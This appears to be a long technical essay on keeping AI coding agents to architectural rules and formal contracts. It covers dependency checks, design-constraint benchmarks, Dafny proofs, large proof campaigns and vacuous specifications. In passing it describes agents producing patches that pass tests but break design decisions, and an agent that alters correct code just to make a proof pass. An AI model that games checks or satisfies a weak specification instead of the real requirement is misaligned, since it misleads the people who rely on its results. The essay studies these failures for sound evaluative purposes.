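The violations that ContextCov found in existing code suggest that a written rule may describe the architecture a team wants instead of the one it has. Ghimire and Damian measured how often this happens, using context files from 3,346 open-source projects. They found 357 sentences that stated dependency rules, but could match only 176 to the code closely enough for a check. They split the compound sentences among these and removed duplicates, which left 184 rules from 115 projects.

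An import checker tested each rule against the code as it stood when the rule was written, and a person reviewed every violation it reported. The code already broke 33 of the 184 rules (18%). In 26 of the 33 cases, all the offending imports predated the project's first context file. The code later came to follow hardly any of these rules. The real number of rules broken from the start is probably higher, because the checker missed a violation in five of 40 rules it had passed.

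One project told agents not to import the interface library MUI and added that the team was removing it. The number of MUI imports fell from 132 when the rule was written to 74 at the end of the study. Another project banned its business code from importing a standard Go package for handling JSON data, but that code imported the package 107 times both at the start and at the end. If Lopopolo is right that agents copy the patterns around them, an agent working there may well follow those 107 examples instead of the rule in its instructions.

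A gate that allowed no violations would block every change to such a project. A team can instead list the existing violations as exceptions and reject only new ones. If the check also fails when a listed violation no longer exists, someone has to delete the entry, and the list can only get shorter. Ghimire and Damian similarly recommend that the written rule state the target, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

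#### Violations in later commits

Ghimire and Damian also examined 7,480 commits (saved sets of changes) that touched the relevant code after the rules existed. Of the 1,728 commits with a visible sign of an agent's help, 5 (0.29%) added a confirmed violation, compared with 9 (0.16%) of the 5,752 other commits. When the researchers compared commits within the same projects, the odds of a violation were 2.6 times as high for agent-assisted commits, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.7 to 10.2, so the data are compatible with both no difference and a large one. A reliable answer would take about 54,000 commits.

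The low violation rates are reassuring about the code that ends up in these projects, whoever wrote it. They are weaker evidence of how often agents break the rules in their first drafts, because an agent or a reviewer may have removed other violations before the commit. Some of the "other" commits probably involved agents that left no trace.

### The cost of structural requirements

Even if agents mostly respect dependency rules, complying may make the rest of their work worse. In *Constraint Decay*, Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026) asked agents to build the same web service from a detailed description of its interface. Some prompts left the internal design open, while others required a layered architecture, a particular database, a particular library for accessing it, or a combination of these. The researchers tested each finished service with a suite of 291 assertions.

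The more capable combinations of agent and model passed 30 percentage points fewer assertions, on average, when they had to meet all three requirements than when they had none. The best of them fell from 95.6% to 78.6%. Dente and colleagues also compared pairs of tasks that differed in only one requirement:

| Added requirement | Average change in assertions passed |
|---|---|
| Layered architecture | −9.1 points |
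| PostgreSQL database | −19.3 points |
| SQLite database | −14.3 points |
| SQLAlchemy library | −1.5 points |
| Sequelize library | −0.6 points |

Most of the decline comes from the database requirement. It restricts the design, but it also adds work, because the agent has to define tables, open connections and write correct queries. Without one, the agent could keep everything in memory. The 9.1-point loss from layers better indicates how much a dependency rule lowers performance, though part of that loss may come from the extra files that four layers require.

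The agents seldom ignored the requirements. Of the runs that had structural requirements and passed the tests, at most 0.7% broke one. When the agents failed, they usually produced a service that started correctly and had the required structure but returned wrong results. However, the check on layers was weaker than the instruction. The prompt allowed only the service layer to use the data-access layer, but the checker looked only for imports from a lower layer to a higher one. A request handler that imported the data-access code directly would have passed.

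The checks also ran only after the agents had finished, so this experiment measures the drawbacks of asking for a structure, not the effect of enforcing one. An agent that received an error message about a misplaced import could have tried to fix the import, though the message wouldn't have helped it fix a faulty database query.

Adding requirements didn't always worsen results. GPT-5.2 passed 78.2% of assertions with no requirements, 49.3% with one, 27.1% with two and 48.0% with all three. The third requirement specified the library for database access, and Dente and colleagues suggest that this made the intended approach clearer. A constraint can plausibly help by settling a choice the agent would otherwise have to make, but the exact figures are uncertain because the model attempted only 16 tasks.

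### Patches that pass the tests and break the design

Dente and colleagues wrote their requirements into the prompt, but in established projects many design decisions are recorded only in old discussions between reviewers. In *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used language models to extract such decisions from past code reviews and had people check them. The resulting benchmark has 495 issues and 1,787 design constraints.

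One of the issues concerns duplicate results from a database query in Django. An early patch added a call to `distinct()` and passed the tests, but the developers withdrew it because it didn't work properly with PostgreSQL. Almost ten years later, reviewers compared three solutions and chose `Exists()` instead. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, the agent used `distinct()` and passed every test in the benchmark.

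Across seven combinations of agent and model, only 33 to 50% of patches satisfied all the design constraints that applied to them, around 40% broke at least one, and the rest had no applicable constraints. Passing the tests was almost unrelated to following the constraints. The strongest association was 0.12, on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect).

Three language models judged compliance by majority vote and agreed with human experts on 80.8% of a sample. Errors in those judgments would make any association look weaker than it is. But ContextCov's executable checks led to much the same result, so judging errors are less likely to explain all of it.

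Few of these constraints could be written as dependency rules. A search of the parsed code could check one of them, which required a Django function to catch a single type of error instead of a broad class of errors. The `distinct()` problem needs a test that runs on PostgreSQL. *SWE-Gate* (2026) presents a benchmark that applies this idea more widely. Each task has an executable test for a reviewer's constraint as well as functional tests. Each also has one reference patch that repairs the fault but fails the constraint test, and another that passes all the tests. The second patch confirms that a working repair can satisfy the constraint.

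Yu and colleagues also showed agents the relevant constraints and asked them to revise their patches. Claude Sonnet 4.5's violation rate fell from 37.2% to 30.8%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 39.9% to 35.3%. GPT-5 passed slightly more tests after revising, but the other models tested this way passed fewer, so some of the changes that improved the design also broke the fix.

### When a constraint helps the agent

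A constraint rules out some of the ways to complete a task. This helps when it removes wrong solutions. The stock rule, for example, stops the agent from writing its own update command and makes it use the function that checks and subtracts in one step. A constraint has a drawback when it excludes the solution the model produces most reliably, or when it requires the agent to write more code. If the team required six layers for a one-page stock report, the agent would have six places to make a mistake, with little benefit.

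The form of the feedback probably matters too. Sharma's agents received the file, line and rule for each violation, and they solved slightly more issues. Yu and colleagues' agents received descriptions of design decisions and had to work out how these applied to a finished patch. But the two experiments also used different models, tasks and rules, so the comparison can only suggest an explanation. A direct test would give two groups of agents the same rules and the same number of attempts, but run the checks for only one group. Hidden tests would measure whether the patches worked, and independent reviewers would assess the design.

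Even that experiment wouldn't test whether an architecture makes later changes easier, which is the main reason to have one. Sharma, Yu and Dente all scored a single piece of work as soon as the agent finished it. At that point, a team has had all the drawbacks of a dependency rule and little of the benefit. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to let agents develop the same program over hundreds of changes, with and without the rules, and compare how often the later changes fail. OpenAI's project lasted long enough but had no comparison project.

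Until someone runs such a trial, it makes sense to reserve blocking checks for rules that, if broken, could cause a fault the tests would miss. The stock rule qualifies, but departures from a preferred folder layout can trigger a warning or be left for a later clean-up. Structural checks and ordinary tests should run together after every repair, because an agent that moves code to pass one can easily make the other fail.

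## Proving that the code meets its contract

A dependency rule can make every part of the warehouse program reserve goods through one function, but then every part depends on that function being right. Tests catch many mistakes in the function, but a verifier accepts it only with a proof that it meets its contract for every input the contract allows.

### From a contract to logical conditions

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. In a Dafny version of `reserve`, the preconditions follow the word `requires` and the postconditions follow `ensures`:

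```dafny
method Reserve(stock: int, qty: int) returns (left: int, ok: bool)
  requires stock >= 0
  requires qty > 0
  ensures ok <==> qty <= stock
  ensures ok ==> left == stock - qty
  ensures !ok ==> left == stock
{
  if qty <= stock {
    left := stock - qty;
    ok := true;
  } else {
    left := stock;
    ok := false;
  }
}
```

Here `left` is the new stock, and `ok` records whether the function accepted the order. The symbol `<==>` means "exactly when", `==>` means "implies" and `!` means "not". Together, the three postconditions express requirements R1 and R2.

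Dafny checks this without running the function. It derives logical statements, known as verification conditions, from the contract and the code. If they are all true, the code meets the contract. The method descends from Hoare's. For an assignment, the verifier takes whatever must be true afterwards and replaces the variable with the value the code gives it. For an `if`, it writes a condition for each branch and adds the test's outcome to that branch's assumptions.

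In the branch that accepts the order, `left` becomes `stock - qty` and `ok` becomes true. Substituting those values into the three postconditions gives:

```
assume   stock >= 0,  qty > 0,  qty <= stock
show     true  <==> qty <= stock
         true  ==>  stock - qty == stock - qty
         false ==>  stock - qty == stock
```

The first statement reduces to `qty <= stock`, which is already an assumption. The second compares a number with itself, and the third is true because a false statement implies anything. The branch that refuses the order gives:

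```
assume   stock >= 0,  qty > 0,  qty > stock
show     false <==> qty <= stock
         false ==>  stock == stock - qty
         true  ==>  stock == stock
```

Here the quantity exceeds the stock, so `qty <= stock` is false and the first statement holds. The other two are again trivial. This short proof covers every permitted pair of numbers. Stock also never becomes negative, because it starts at zero or more and the function subtracts only when there is enough. Dafny's `int` has no upper limit, but in a language like C, the proof would also have to show that no calculation exceeds the largest number the machine can store.

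Now suppose that an agent writes `qty <= stock + 1` in the test. All three example tests still pass, because the function still accepts orders for three and ten items from a stock of ten and still refuses an order for twelve. The condition for the accepting branch, however, has changed:

```
assume   stock >= 0,  qty > 0,  qty <= stock + 1
show     qty <= stock
```

Dafny passes such conditions to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic constraints. To prove a condition, the solver looks for values that make the assumptions true and the conclusion false. No such values exist for the original code, since a quantity cannot be both at most the stock and greater than it. For the altered code, any quantity one greater than the stock is a counterexample. The smallest is a stock of 0 and a quantity of 1, for which the function accepts the order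 and leaves a stock of −1.

### Callers and loops

The precondition `qty > 0` played no part in that proof. A request for −3 units would still satisfy all three postconditions. The precondition instead places a demand on callers, because Dafny rejects any call whose arguments might violate it. This function, which works through a list of orders, has to meet that demand:

```dafny
method ReserveAll(stock: int, orders: seq<int>) returns (left: int)
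  requires stock >= 0
  requires forall k :: 0 <= k < |orders| ==> orders[k] > 0
  ensures 0 <= left <= stock
{
  left := stock;
  var i := 0;
  while i < |orders|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |orders|
    invariant 0 <= left <= stock
  {
    var ok: bool;
    left, ok := Reserve(left, orders[i]);
    i := i + 1;
  }
}
```

A loop may run any number of times, so the verifier can't examine each pass separately. It needs a loop invariant, a condition that is true before the first pass and that every pass preserves. The important invariant here is that the remaining stock stays between zero and the original stock. Each call to `Reserve` either leaves the stock unchanged or subtracts a positive quantity no greater than what remains, so it preserves the invariant. Dafny proves this using only the contract of `Reserve`, not its code. An agent can therefore rewrite the body of `Reserve` without invalidating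 the proof of `ReserveAll`, as long as the new body meets the same contract.

Without the line `invariant 0 <= left <= stock`, Dafny would reject the function even though the code is correct. Writing extra lines like this is the main burden of using such a tool. According to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025), users often have to add assertions, loop invariants and clauses showing that a loop eventually stops, which requires more formal logic than most developers have learned. The post proposes dafny-annotator, which combines a language model with a search to write these lines automatically.

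### Why a wrong proof doesn't get through

An agent uses a verifier much as it uses a compiler. It writes the code and annotations, runs the tool, checks which condition failed, and tries again. A failure can mean that the code is wrong, an annotation is missing, or the contract is impossible to satisfy. The agent has to work out which, preferably without being allowed to change the contract.

In proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq), a person or a model writes the proof, and a comparatively small program called the kernel checks every step against fixed logical rules. Each rule derives only true statements from true statements, so a proof that follows the rules can't reach a false conclusion from true assumptions. Logicians call a checker that enforces such rules sound. If a model cites a theorem that doesn't exist or skips a difficult case, the kernel rejects the proof,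 however convincing it looks.

So nobody has to trust the model or read its proofs. In *We have proof automation now* (Langley, 2026), the cryptographic engineer Adam Langley observes that once the statement to prove is correct, in theory only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. He adds that in practice, programmers have to repair proofs when the code changes, which is easier if the proofs have a sensible structure, and that checking a sufficiently complicated proof can use up a computer's memory.

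The guarantee depends on the checker. A fault in the kernel or a false assumption could let a wrong proof through, and a tool like Dafny has more parts that could be faulty, including its translation of programs into conditions and the solver. A rejection is much weaker evidence than an acceptance, because the tool may have failed to prove something true. Langley describes how easily a programmer using F*, another language that relies on a solver, can write a condition that keeps the solver running for hours. Regular users learn what the solver can handle and write their programs accordingly.

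Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* explains that restricting the mathematics usually makes reasoning easier to automate, while more general mathematics lets people prove more but leaves more of the work to them. Language models matter mainly because they can now do much of that work, and a sound checker makes their frequent mistakes harmless.

### Agents that write new code with a proof

Agents can design new code so that it is easier to prove correct, and they can keep changing it as long as the proof still goes through. Kim Morrison leads one such project, lean-zip, a Lean program that compresses files in a common format. Its main theorem is that compressing any data and then decompressing it returns exactly the original. As Lorica (2026) explains in *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards*, AI agents made the program faster by repeatedly rewriting it, and Lean rechecked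 the proof after each change. If a change broke the proof, the agents had to get the proof working again before anyone could accept the change.

In one benchmark, lean-zip compressed 212 MB of test files in 4.57 seconds, while a Rust implementation took 5.77. Some highly optimised libraries were faster, and lean-zip used more memory. The result is useful because engineers often avoid optimisation as too risky, and here any change that would have corrupted data would have broken the proof. But the theorem covers only the round trip, and a program that returned its input unchanged would also satisfy it, so the project needs benchmarks to show that lean-zip compresses well.

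Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes an interpreter for a subset of Python that Claude wrote in Rust. Claude used Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, to prove that the interpreter follows a formal description of how Python behaves.

The proof can't establish that this description matches Python itself, so the researchers also tested the interpreter against CPython, the standard implementation. The Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that the two gave the same result on 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The roughly 850 differences were all known edge cases.

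The largest range of new verified code comes from Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental cryptography library written entirely by language models. Its developers start with a Lean specification of each algorithm and a model of each type of processor. The language models then write assembly code and prove that it computes what the specification requires. The library covers every algorithm used by the popular Python package `cryptography`, on six types of processor. People usually avoid writing this much assembly because it is hard to review. Here the proofs replace much of that review, so the code can be as intricate as speed requires.

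### Success rates on VeriContest

These projects are successes that someone chose to publish, so they don't show how often an agent would succeed on a task picked in advance. A benchmark such as VeriContest can measure that. It includes 687 programming problems for which a system has to produce verified Rust code, and its end-to-end score covers the whole process from problem to verified program.

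Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) report in *Verified but Vacuous* that their system VCG succeeded in 535 of 6,870 attempts (7.79%). VCG runs Claude Opus 4.7 in seven roles. One agent divides the problem into components, others write the specifications and the code in Dafny, and another runs the verifier and makes repairs until Dafny accepts the result. Dafny then translates the program into Rust.

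For comparison, Vempaty and colleagues cite two scores from the benchmark's creators: 1.88% for Opus 4.7 with a single attempt at each problem, and 5.51% for GPT-5.5, the best published result until then. VCG made ten attempts at each problem, but this doesn't inflate its score of 7.79%, which is the proportion of attempts that succeeded, not the proportion of problems solved at least once. Vempaty and colleagues still decline to call the comparison fair, because the repair loop inside each attempt gave VCG chances to correct itself that a single answer doesn't allow, and the systems also differed in their prompts and tools.

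Developers have since released stronger models than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so current agents would probably score higher. But even the best system in these results failed more than nine times out of ten on self-contained exercises, so a team could not have expected verified code from it.

### Proofs about software that already exists

Most software that needs protection is already in use, and nobody wrote it with a proof in mind. Proving something about existing code tests a different ability, because the agent doesn't have to invent a program but can't choose a design that makes the proof easier.

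#### Crash-freedom in 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem published proofs about 123 open-source libraries in OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continually fuzzes widely used software, feeding it generated inputs to try to make it crash. Each fuzz test has an entry point, a small program that takes a string of bytes and passes it to the library. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the researchers wrote each test's expected outcome as a formal statement that, for any input under 64 MB, the program exits normally without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them.

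The proofs cover every possible input under 64 MB. There are more than 2^500,000,000 of these, while a fuzzer might try billions. Attempting the proofs also exposed bugs. According to OpenNET, Claude found and fixed hundreds that fuzzing had missed, including a buffer overflow in libexpat, a library for reading XML files.

The statements describe compiled programs for RISC-V, a processor type with a relatively simple instruction set. Verifying compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, since any mistake it made would be in the code being verified. The researchers modelled each program as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory and all its libraries built in. Most people run these libraries on other processors and load them differently, so the proofs don't directly apply to the copies on an ordinary laptop.

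Crash-freedom is also a modest requirement. A library that misreads every date but never crashes would meet it, unless a fuzz test happened to check dates. Claude did prove the stronger property that the Linux kernel's zlib compression code conforms to the published description of the format.

#### Security guarantees in Signal

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Code handles more demanding properties. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) applied it to `libsignal`, which implements the encryption protocol of the messaging app Signal. An agent guided by people wrote the specifications in Lean, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without supervision. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel had checked it against the specification people had approved.

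The proved properties include forward secrecy (someone who steals today's keys can't read earlier messages) and post-compromise security (a conversation can become secure again after a theft). Earlier work had proved such properties for protocols on paper. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe their proofs as the first to connect them to the unmodified code of a widely used implementation, in this case machine code for AArch64, the 64-bit ARM processors found in most phones. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover only a small test program that is built from `libsignal` and handles sessions and messages between two people.

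The team also put two previously fixed bugs back into a separate copy of the code. In both cases the system produced a machine-checked proof that the copy was insecure, as Schock (2026) reports in *AlphaProof Code*. Such a proof is better evidence of insecurity than a failed attempt to prove the copy secure, because a prover can fail on secure code too. Still, the team knew in advance which bugs it was looking for.

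#### Line-by-line copies of CPython

An easier method is to prove properties of a copy of the code. In *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 5.5 rewrote functions from CPython in Lean, line by line. Before attempting any proofs, they tested each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. A function counted as finished only after a different agent had reviewed the work.

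By 9 November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed, about 16% of CPython. The work led to 418 bug reports. Most concern small faults, but about 55 describe ways ordinary Python code can crash the interpreter or corrupt its memory. The proofs apply to the copies, so if the tests missed a difference between a copy and the original function, the original would remain unproved. The method still works for finding bugs, because anyone can run the original code and see whether it fails.

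| | Anthropic and Theorem | AlphaProof Code | Andrews and Zhang |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the proofs describe | Compiled RISC-V programs | A compiled AArch64 program | Lean copies of functions |
| Main property | No crashes, memory errors or failed assertions | Security guarantees of Signal's protocol | Statements about individual functions |
| Extent | 239 entry points in 123 libraries | Sessions and messages between two people | 4,071 functions |
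| Checker | Rocq | Lean | Lean |
| Size | About 180 million lines | About 6.5 million lines | 613,318 lines, including the copies |
| What links the proofs to real use | A model of RISC-V and Linux | A model of AArch64 | Tests against real Python |

Programmers can also translate source code into a proof language by fixed rules, which is the approach Tolmach and Klaus prefer for models of code. Lorica mentions that Microsoft researchers do this for parts of the cryptographic library SymCrypt. The tool Aeneas translates the Rust code into Lean, AI helps with the proofs, and experts remain responsible for the important specifications.

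### What the proofs cost

Before language models, what a proof required was mostly expert time. The best-known example is seL4, a small operating-system kernel. Langley cites a retrospective on the project, which found that the engineers spent about ten times as long on proofs as on design and implementation, and wrote more than 20 lines of proof for each line of C. According to the Dafny post, the proofs for CompCert, a verified C compiler, are eight times as long as the compiler.

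Agents write far longer proofs. For the OSS-Fuzz work, OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines for a compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions, or about 33 lines per instruction. A proof about compiled code has to cover the whole program, including the standard library, and the agents had little reason to be brief. Proofs this long would have been impractical for people to write. Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, describes formal verification as too expensive for almost everyone until now.

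The length of the proofs matters less than it would in ordinary code, because nobody has to read them. These projects were quick in calendar time. Anthropic says the work on 123 libraries took a few weeks, and Schock gives four weeks for Signal, which DeepMind says would previously have taken experts years. The published line counts aren't a precise measure of effort either. *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) gives over three million lines, while the same project's technical report gives 6.5 million.

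People still have to work on the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to mean what it seems to mean. For Signal, it included about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor model. That is only 0.4% of the length of the proofs, but it's a lot of dense logic to read, and a mistake in it could undermine the proofs.

A proof also needs upkeep, because every later change to the code may break part of it. The seL4 engineers had to structure theirs carefully to limit the repairs. Langley suggests that such breakage may matter much less with enough automation, since an agent can write a new proof. The history of lean-zip supports him for one program of moderate size. It is much less clear whether this holds for millions of lines of proof about machine code, where recompiling the program can change thousands of instructions.

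### Why the benchmark and the campaigns disagree

VCG failed on 92% of the programming exercises in VeriContest in the same year that agents proved security properties of Signal. Much of the difference comes from what the agents had to produce. VCG began with a problem in ordinary language and had to write the specification, the code and the proof. The campaigns on existing software began with code that mostly worked. They also had much better specifications, either converted from existing fuzz tests or approved by experts.

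The number of attempts matters as well, because a sound checker recognises a correct proof as soon as one appears. If each attempt has a probability p of success and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt at a proof independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 18% after ten attempts and 98% after 200. Real attempts aren't independent, since a model may keep failing for the same reason, though it can also learn from the error messages. An effort that runs for weeks can try many more approaches than a benchmark allows, and can split a difficult theorem into smaller ones and keep each one it proves.

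Extra attempts help much less with the specification. If a system misreads the problem and proves that its code meets the wrong contract, the verifier will accept the proof, and more attempts will only produce more proofs like it. So the formula applies to the campaigns much better than to an end-to-end benchmark.

The counting method also favours the campaigns. VeriContest counts every failure, whereas the 239 entry points are only those for which Claude succeeded. According to EconoTimes, Anthropic is also publishing specifications for targets that Claude could not prove, so some attempts failed. The campaigns also had easier properties to prove, because showing that a program never crashes usually takes less insight than showing that it always gives the right answer. The campaigns are also more recent, and Andrews and Zhang used Opus 5.5, which is several versions newer than the model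 behind VCG.

The published figures don't show how much each of these contributes. One could find out by giving current agents the VeriContest problems with correct specifications and varying only the time they have to find a proof. If the success rate rose sharply, a team that writes good contracts could expect its agents to succeed much more often than the end-to-end scores suggest.

### What is hard to prove

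`Reserve` is easy to verify because it only calculates with two numbers. In the real warehouse program, the stock is in a database, and the code has to send a command and wait for an answer. The verifier has no access to the database's code, so the team must write a contract for the database, which the verifier assumes without proof. Suppose the contract says that the database either changes the stock and confirms it, or refuses and changes nothing. If the database subtracts three cups but the network fails before the confirmation arrives, the program can't tell whether the reservation exists, and trying again may subtract the cups twice. The proof is still valid, but it doesn't cover this case because it assumes that the database always answers.

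A more accurate contract would include a third outcome, in which the caller gets no answer and the stock may or may not have changed. The code would then need a way to recover, such as numbering each request so that the database can ignore repeats. Calls to payment companies and delivery services raise the same problem, and these companies can also change how their systems behave without telling anyone.

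Even a program that uses no outside service depends on the operating system and the processor. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, lists the assumptions behind one proof about such a program. The security firm Zellic and its partner V12 proved a property of a complete program for x86, the type of processor in most PCs and servers. The program uses glibc, the standard C library on most Linux systems. The proof assumes one specific model of processor, a kernel that never refuses a request for memory, and no interference from outside the process. It also allows the program to crash while glibc is starting up, before any of the programmer's own code runs.

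Leip's account also shows how much the platform affects the difficulty. Before the main program starts, glibc on x86 runs about ten times as many distinct instructions as musl, the simpler C library that Anthropic and Theorem used on RISC-V. One function that compares two pieces of text takes 14 instructions with musl on RISC-V. The version that glibc selected for Zellic's processor takes 316, with 45 jumps.

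Time is hard to handle for several reasons. The Dafny contract for `Reserve` doesn't mention it, so a version that took an hour to answer would pass. Proofs about several threads have to cover every order in which their steps can occur, and both Anthropic's model and Zellic's allow only one thread. In cryptography, an attacker who measures how long an operation takes may be able to work out the key. Verified Garbage addresses this with a proof that its code runs in constant time, meaning that its timing doesn't depend on secret data. That proof relies on a model of each processor, and a real chip whose instructions take different amounts of time for different values could still leak secrets.

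Some interfaces are hard to specify because nobody has ever fully described them. Andrews and Zhang point out that Python has a reference manual but no precise definition, so in practice the language is whatever CPython does. Anthropic had the same difficulty with the Messages API, through which customers' software reaches Claude. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) reports that Claude rewrote the core of this service from Python to Rust in about a week. Checking the rewrite was harder, because users of a live system often rely on quirks that no test or document mentions. The engineers therefore used the old version as the oracle, and teams of Claude agents found and fixed the differences between the two. This method needs no written definition of correct behaviour, but it can reveal a difference only for the requests that someone compares, and it preserves the old version's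 mistakes unless a person decides to correct them.

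## Checking that the specification says what was meant

A verifier compares code with a contract, so it can't detect that the contract itself is wrong. In the Dafny contract for `Reserve`, the clause `ok <==> qty <= stock` combines two requirements: the function may accept an order only if there is enough stock, and it must accept the order if there is. Suppose an agent writes `==>` instead of `<==>`. The contract then no longer requires the function to accept anything:

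```dafny
method Reserve(stock: int, qty: int) returns (left: int, ok: bool)
  requires stock >= 0
  requires qty > 0
  ensures ok ==> qty <= stock
  ensures ok ==> left == stock - qty
  ensures !ok ==> left == stock
{
  left := stock;
  ok := false;
}
```

This function refuses every order, and Dafny accepts it. The first two postconditions hold automatically because `ok` is always false, and the last holds because the stock doesn't change. Dafny can also still prove `ReserveAll`, since the weaker contract is enough to keep the stock from going negative. The specification is vacuous, meaning that it is so weak or so detached from the code that wrong programs satisfy it.

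### Accepting wrong behaviour and rejecting right behaviour

A specification can also reject correct behaviour, as well as accept wrong behaviour like the contract above. With the clause `ok <==> qty < stock`, for example, Dafny would reject the correct code, because that code accepts an order for the entire stock. The failed proof gives someone a reason to check the contract. But an agent whose only goal is a passing proof may change the code to match the contract, which would prevent customers from buying the last cup.

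Researchers often discuss these errors in terms of soundness and completeness, but they disagree on which is which. Lahiri calls a specification sound if it never rejects correct behaviour, whereas *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) calls it sound if it never accepts incorrect behaviour.

Preconditions can be wrong too. Nair, Liu and colleagues show this in *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) with a simple requirement that a function take a whole number x and return any larger whole number y. They tested several contracts against six correct outputs, six incorrect outputs and three inputs the function must handle (−1, 0 and 1).

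| Precondition | Postcondition | Right outputs accepted | Wrong outputs rejected | Required inputs accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | y ≥ x | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| None | y = x + 1 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 3 of 3 |
| x > 0 | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 1 of 3 |
| False | y > x | 6 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 0 of 3 |

The contract in the last row has a perfect postcondition but is useless because its precondition is never true. Nobody may call the function, and a verifier will accept any code for it. *DafnyCert* (Silva, Amaral and colleagues, 2026) reserves the word "vacuous" for this case. The postcondition y = x + 1 does less harm because a function that meets it is still correct, even though it rules out some acceptable answers.

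Impossible assumptions can arise by accident when a model translates prose into logic. Tolmach and Klaus describe a test in which researchers gave a translation model the deliberately false step that if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 51 (the correct value is 45). The model's translation declared x to be a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5. Anything follows from an impossible assumption, so the false step became provable.

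### Three questions about a verified program

Studies of verified code often report only the share of programs that the verifier accepted. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty and colleagues argue that this figure hides three separate questions:

- Did the verifier accept the program?
- Does the proof refer to the specification?
- Does the specification match the requirement?

A quick search of the code checks whether a proof refers to the specification. The method must have at least one postcondition (an `ensures` clause) that names a predicate or function from the separate specification file. Suppose that file defines `MaxCorrect`, which describes the largest number in a list. If the method has no `ensures` clause, the proof doesn't use `MaxCorrect`, and Dafny accepts the method whatever number it returns.

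Vempaty and colleagues reran Li and colleagues' 2025 pipeline with Claude Opus 4.7 and applied the search to it. In this pipeline, the model writes a program in Dafny, and Dafny translates it into Python.

| | HumanEval | LeetCodeDataset | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs attempted | 1,640 | 2,280 | 10,550 |
| Programs that Dafny accepted | 99.1% | 97.2% | 92.2% |
| Accepted programs with any postcondition | 5.3% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
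| Accepted programs with a postcondition that refers to the specification | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.3% |

The likely cause is the example in the pipeline's prompt, which had no postcondition. It listed expected results in `expect` statements instead, which Dafny assumes are true during verification and checks only when the program runs. So for most programs, Dafny had proved that the code would finish and wouldn't do anything illegal, such as reading past the end of a list, but had proved nothing general about its results. The code was mostly good, and 92.6% of the HumanEval programs passed the benchmark's basic tests. Vempaty and colleagues therefore blame the way people summarise such results, not the pipeline.

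They also caution that a missing reference doesn't prove a specification empty. The clause `ensures r == 2 * x` is a full contract for a function that doubles a number, but it fails the search because it names nothing from another file. The search also accepts a named predicate that is always true. The 1.9% therefore partly reflects how the model laid out its files. More tellingly, 94.7% of the accepted HumanEval programs had no postcondition.

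VCG, the team's own system, rejects any component that fails the search, so all of its verified programs refer to a specification. Hidden tests still failed for 124 of 1,080 verified programs on the MBPP-Rust benchmark (11.5%) and for 229 of 1,545 on VeriContest (14.8%). These failures could come from a specification that doesn't match the requirement, a fault in the translation from Dafny to Rust, or a fault in the tests, and the study doesn't separate these causes.

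That left 1,316 VeriContest programs that had a proof and passed the tests. Only 535 of them (40.7%) also had a specification that passed the benchmark's checks. The code in the other 781 was apparently right but the specification was not, so it might not stop an agent from breaking the code later.

### Running the contract on right and wrong answers

One of those checks uses Post2Exe, a tool that Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) present in *VeriContest*. It turns a postcondition into an ordinary program that takes an input and an output and returns true or false. One can then run it on answers already known to be right or wrong. In Python, the weak contract for `Reserve` would become:

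```python
def allowed(stock, qty, left, ok):
    return ((not ok or qty <= stock)
            and (not ok or left == stock - qty)
            and (ok or left == stock))
```

The table shows what happens with a stock of ten.

| Order | Output | Correct? | Weak contract | Full contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 left, accepted | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 3 | 6 left, accepted | No | Rejects | Rejects |
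| 3 | 10 left, refused | No | Accepts | Rejects |
| 12 | 10 left, refused | Yes | Accepts | Accepts |
| 12 | −2 left, accepted | No | Rejects | Rejects |

The unjustified refusal in the third row reveals the missing requirement. Right answers alone would not have revealed it, because both contracts accept all of them.

The method needs many wrong answers. Xie and colleagues produced theirs by running deliberately broken versions of each program and by altering correct outputs. The median problem has about 270 right answers and 2,610 wrong ones. Experts had already reviewed the specifications, but Post2Exe still found 60 that accepted a wrong answer. One accepted −9 and −8 for a task where the program must return the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or −1 for both if the number is absent.

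Post2Exe could convert 85% of the benchmark's postconditions. People had to check the rest, which included conditions over an unlimited range of values that no program could finish testing.

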